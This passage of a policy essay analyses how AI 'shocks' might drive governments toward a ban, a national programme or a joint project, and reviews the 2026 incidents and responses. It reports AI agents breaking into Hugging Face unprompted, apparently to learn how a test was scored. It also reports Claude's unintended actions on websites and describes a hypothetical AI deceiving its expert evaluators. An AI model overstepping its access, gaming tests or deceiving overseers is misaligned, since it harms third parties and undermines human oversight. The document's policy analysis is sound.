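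Tan replies that the race has already started, so a rival's progress is the default. That is true of research, but neither government has yet reached the final decision in the model, and they still talk to each other. I think the two models together suggest that a shock could change behaviour a great deal if each government could check that the other had stopped, and very little if it couldn't. But even inspection is risky near the end of the race, because a state that learns its rival is almost ready may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

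Tan's preferred remedies change the payoffs directly. One is a large deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. To work perfectly, the deposit would have to be twice one state's losses from a global disaster. Tan admits that nobody could pay that much, though a smaller deposit would help. The other remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a 40% share removes the advantage of being first. This is a good argument for a joint project that shares generously, but Forethought's plan would let China buy at most 23%.

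### What would the shock have to show?

Even if a shock made both governments act, they could choose any of several policies, depending largely on what people thought had gone wrong.

| What people conclude from the shock | Policy it favours |
|---|---|
| Nobody can control AI this capable | A ban |
| A rival is ahead, or AI wins wars | A national programme |
| AI can be controlled, but competition made its developers careless | A joint project |
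| The best researchers had enough time and still couldn't make it safe | A ban, then perhaps an augmentation alliance |

Many of the shocks people expect would increase demand for AI. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay that supports a halt, examines whether each kind of event would be sudden and surprising, whether people would blame AI for it, and whether they would then turn against AI development. An AI-designed pandemic would be terrifying, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and governments would want AI to help find a vaccine. A successful attack by AI-controlled drones would make other armies want the same drones. After a cyberattack on a power grid, companies would probably buy AI to defend themselves, and if a hostile state was responsible, the public would blame that state.

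A joint project would need a more specific kind of crisis. For example, an American company might skip a safety test because a Chinese competitor is about to release a similar model. The American model's agents might then disable banks in both countries, and investigators might find that a slower laboratory had discovered the fault months earlier and kept it secret. This would suggest that AI can be made safe with care, that competition and secrecy got in the way, and that neither country can protect itself alone. If only American banks failed, China could treat the accident as America's problem, much as other countries treated Three Mile Island.

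Even then, governments would have easier options. They could make the test compulsory and require companies to report faults to one another. A joint project would become attractive only if companies had evaded such rules, or if governments believed the next system was too dangerous for any one country to own. That belief is close to a reason for a ban, and a frightened public might not see why a joint project should continue developing the same technology.

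An augmentation alliance would need a more unusual crisis. Suppose leading researchers from several countries spent years examining an AI system, with all the money and computing they wanted, and agreed that it was safe. Then they discovered that it had deceived them all, and its operators barely managed to shut it down. Haste and greed wouldn't explain the failure, so some people would conclude that the problem was too hard for unaugmented humans. Others would ask for better instruments or for other AIs to do the checking. Governments would also have to stop AI development first, because augmentation would take decades to help.

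A policy window is unlikely to stay open for those decades. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that windows close as attention moves on and interests recover. An alliance could use one to change laws and start research, but its members would have to keep paying long after the fear had faded. Some shocks could also set the alliance back. After an AI-designed pandemic, governments would probably tighten their control of biology laboratories, including some that augmentation depends on.

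Augmentation might also get a shock if one country announced that it had found a way to raise intelligence dramatically. Other governments could ask to share the method. But after Sputnik, Americans tried to overtake the Soviet Union, and the Belfer Center's defence plan suggests that they might react the same way again.

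## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

In 2026, AI systems did several alarming things in public, and governments had to decide how to react. These events partly tested the theory that shocks make agreement possible.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

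On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic called the impact minimal.

AI-assisted cyberattacks were also becoming more common. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that there had been more of them that month than in the previous six months combined. He also said there was evidence that AI had helped with an attack that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

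### The crackdown that came first

The American government took its toughest action of the year in June, a month before the break-in, so the break-in can't have caused it. In April, Anthropic had held back its Mythos model because it was so good at cyberattacks. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the head of the National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

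President Trump responded with an executive order that set up a voluntary testing framework. Companies can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Then Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, and Anthropic had to switch them off until 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that officials decided OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, so OpenAI delayed its full release and split it into restricted tiers.

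The executive order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but a company that refused the voluntary tests would now have reason to fear an export ban. An October article in Lawfare calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

Two days before the export order, Amodei had called for binding rules, with technical tests for AI models like those aircraft must pass. All this supports Krueger's view that politicians and companies can respond to a danger before a disaster. But the American government responded alone, and its order shut out allies as well as rivals. In June, Leicht (2026) called the allies "mere collateral damage" of a domestic policy in *The Moonshot* and thought officials had not seriously considered the effect on them.

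### What the companies did

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The blogger Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Many signers may have been more concerned about how fast AI was improving than about the break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) linked the letter to unsettling advances in AI capability that summer, and reported that no company thought it could slow down alone.

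The companies' leaders went further in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (Malone, 2026) reports that on 9 September OpenAI published an essay with Kingdon's term in its title, *The AI Policy Window Is Open*. Three days later Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed. Grace thinks these four men could simply have agreed to do something about the danger. On 29 September the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

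Trump's adviser David Sacks had told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that they didn't need anyone's permission. He also thought China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down a little. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September to concentrate on safety, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and related work. The company is also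 testing a rule against using a new frontier model to improve the next one during the first 14 days after training.

Sacks was therefore right that the companies could act without a law. But Kokotajlo puts the American lead over China at about six months, and a six-week delay could use up nearly a quarter of that. A company that expects to need several such delays has good reason to want its competitors bound too.

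### Amodei's plan and its critics

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier.

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained, used or released a new frontier model.
- Outside testers would examine the models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees.
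- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successor.
- The government could stop training or deployment if safety measures fell short of what a model's abilities required.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the cost of compliance and small ones can't. He was thinking of the many small custom models that businesses now use, but Amodei's principles apply only near the frontier, so most of those models would be exempt. The objection is stronger for a company trying to catch up with Anthropic, because that company would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

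Other critics thought the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who said the plan would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can yet reliably judge how dangerous a model might become, so official approval could give false comfort. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of the essay but didn't believe Anthropic would fight for its proposals. He pointed out that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

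Amodei doesn't want a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. His plan would slow American companies while trying to keep them ahead of China, which makes it a national plan even though the danger is international.

### What governments did at home

Trump answered the September calls within two days, describing the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and the House had only a week left before its election break. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was recognised and draft solutions existed, but political conditions didn't favour action.

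Lawmakers drafted many bills, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act, whose sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in, would direct a federal agency to develop ways to track and control AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until federal rules were in place.

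The companies' leaders may not have helped their own cause. By late October they were becoming a "monumental political liability" in Washington, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November without waiting for Congress to act. The state alleged that the break-in was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot".

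The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Although the Commission acts for 27 countries, it would be enforcing its own law on companies that sell in its market, which is much closer to national regulation than to a treaty. Even that may be difficult, because some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped, The Next Web reported in October.

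### What governments asked of one another

Before the UN General Assembly in September, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but the United States and China did not endorse the idea, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

On 30 November, Burnham made a more specific proposal, a "Manchester Compact" that he wants members of the G20 group of large economies to agree to when Britain chairs it in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public. Hassabis endorsed the call. Burnham admitted that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November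 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The most surprising response came from China, where in November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Two months earlier, the American president had called that danger a hoax. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is some evidence that people close to the leadership take the danger seriously, though it isn't a negotiating position.

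### Did anyone propose sharing AI, or smarter people?

None of these responses would create a joint AI project, and no government appears to have proposed one in response to the incidents before 5 December. The employees wanted an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. That would share one of the public goods Blomquist and colleagues describe, but it wouldn't give those countries a frontier model.

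The June export order strengthened the case for middle powers to build their own AI. Leicht argued that if frontier AI proves decisive and the United States stays this unreliable, any reasonable country will conclude that it needs a frontier system, however much it costs. Leicht still thought allies' best hope was to secure access by making themselves useful to the American industry. This was one analyst's argument, prompted by an American policy decision rather than an AI accident.

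The nearest development to shared ownership was a commercial one. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October, which would let outside investors buy part of a frontier developer, as in Bostrom's model. But according to Fortune's account of the filing, public shareholders would have almost no control. A single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the choice of most of the board. Nothing suggests that the incidents prompted the sale.

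Altman came closest to the idea of augmentation. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, he wrote that there should be limits on how far superintelligence can surpass people, and that these could rise "as human capabilities grow". Taken literally, this would give AI companies a commercial reason to make people smarter, because the limits on their AI would then rise. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want AI development to stay halted while people are made smarter, would be unlikely to welcome more powerful AI after each gain. Altman may have meant only that people would have better tools, and he didn't propose any research on human intelligence.

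Amodei's view gives even less reason to form an augmentation alliance. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". If today's researchers can achieve that with enough care, nobody needs to wait for cleverer ones. Spending reflects the same assumption. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That is $200 million a year, at least fifty times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give to augmentation in 2026.

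### Were these the right kind of shocks?

Few of the conditions that preceded the treaties on Chernobyl and the ozone layer existed in 2026. The table also shows the scale of the harm. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Incident | Scale of harm | Cause clear? | Harm crossed borders? | Interests aligned? | Solution ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Small | Partly | Little | No | Only national drafts |
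| Claude's actions on websites | Minimal | Partly | Apparently little | No | Company safeguards |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Serious and rising | Often not | Yes | Partly | Ordinary security |

Investigators knew which company's agents had broken into Hugging Face but had more trouble establishing why. OpenAI's first account, relayed by The Decoder, was that the agents broke in to steal the answers to a test. METR's investigators later concluded that they did it mainly to learn how the test was scored. METR has called for independent inquiries into the worst incidents, including how training produces such motives. Until someone can explain that, governments can agree to punish break-ins but can't be sure which rule would prevent them.

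OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so other governments could treat the July incident much as they treated Three Mile Island. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions an earlier incident that did cross a border, a breach of an Australian government health portal in June, and notes that OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. A treaty requiring AI incidents to be reported, like the early-notice convention that followed Chernobyl, would be modest, and the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September is a small step towards it.

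The cyberattacks routinely crossed borders, and most governments want to stop criminals. But governments also carry out cyberattacks themselves, and victims could improve their security more easily than governments could agree on a treaty. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Companies could therefore protect themselves without anyone slowing AI down.

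METR came closest to being a trusted expert body, but Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending METR is independent" because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. If the American president's adviser rejects METR's investigators, Beijing is unlikely to accept their findings about an American company.

### Kokotajlo's revised odds

Kokotajlo's estimates of what governments would do give a rough measure of how much the break-in changed. Host Kevin Frazier read out the new figures in an interview for Lawfare's podcast on 3 August.

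| Plan | Before the break-in | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: a verified deal with China to slow down | 15% | 18% |
| Plan D: race as fast as possible | 30% | 20% |

On these figures, the incident made Plan D, an unrestrained race, ten percentage points less likely and Plan A, a verified slowdown, only three points more likely. The other seven points must have gone to the remaining possibilities, though Frazier didn't say how they were divided. In Plan C, the United States slows down by a few months but keeps its lead over China. In Plan B, it also holds China back, with measures ranging from strict export controls to sabotage or even military strikes. Plan S is a shutdown.

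Kokotajlo didn't fully explain the change, but he said the employees' letter was very encouraging, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. He said the companies had basically planned to race until recently. Their move away from racing would explain the fall in Plan D better than the rise in Plan A, because a company can give up racing without China's agreement.

The estimates also predate Trump's "hoax" remark, the autumn cyberattacks and the Qiushi essay, so they can't show how the rest of the year changed the odds. They are one forecaster's judgement, and three points is a small change in a probability that nobody can measure.

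Kokotajlo had also changed his mind about the order of events. In the published story of Plan A, almost nothing important happens until the United States and China reach a deal. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first, because it would be easier to achieve and would make China more likely to agree. Two days after the interview, his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals called *How to pace the US frontier*, and on 30 September he testified to a Senate subcommittee.

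### Too small, or a push towards national control?

One explanation for the lack of international action is that the shocks were too small. Most of the damage was to computers and services, and Anthropic's incident did very little harm. Bigger shocks could follow. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the break-in combined behaviours researchers had already seen separately, and that future AIs with longer-term goals would fail far more ambitiously. Though small, the incidents drew a lot of attention to AI. Burnham found it "unbelievable" how much more important AI had become as an issue since he took office in July.

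Size is not the whole explanation, though, because not every response was weak. Governments were willing to act forcefully where they already had power, but much less willing to give any of that power to one another. The United States forced a company to withdraw its two best models for nearly three weeks because of what they could do, before any accident on the scale of the one at Hugging Face. California went to court, and Brussels prepared to investigate.

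The measures most likely to pass next would continue this pattern. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks both parties might support forcing companies to protect their models from Chinese theft and tightening chip export controls. A worse incident would probably make such measures more popular. Wiblin argues that stronger controls would also give the US a better position if it ever wanted a treaty, but they would make it harder to win support for a project that shared models with China.

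National control therefore explains the record better than size does, but the evidence covers only about six months, and Trump opposed international rules before any of this happened. A different president might have answered the employees' letter with an invitation to Beijing. Trump's administration also didn't take control of the companies, and after September it mostly left them to police themselves.

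National rules could also create demand for international ones. If American companies had to wait 90 days before using each major new model to build the next, two waits would take about six months, which is the whole lead that Kokotajlo describes. The real loss would be smaller because other research would continue during the waits. But after a few generations, the companies would have a strong interest in making Chinese developers wait too, which could lead to a slowdown agreement.

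The AI incidents of 2026 did not open a route to a joint project or an augmentation alliance. In July a company's safeguards failed, and the natural remedy was better safeguards and someone to inspect them. A laboratory owned by many governments could have made the same mistake. No one concluded that the problem was too hard for existing researchers, although Britain's AI Security Institute came fairly close when it warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would work on much more capable systems. The British government responded by promising new international standards.
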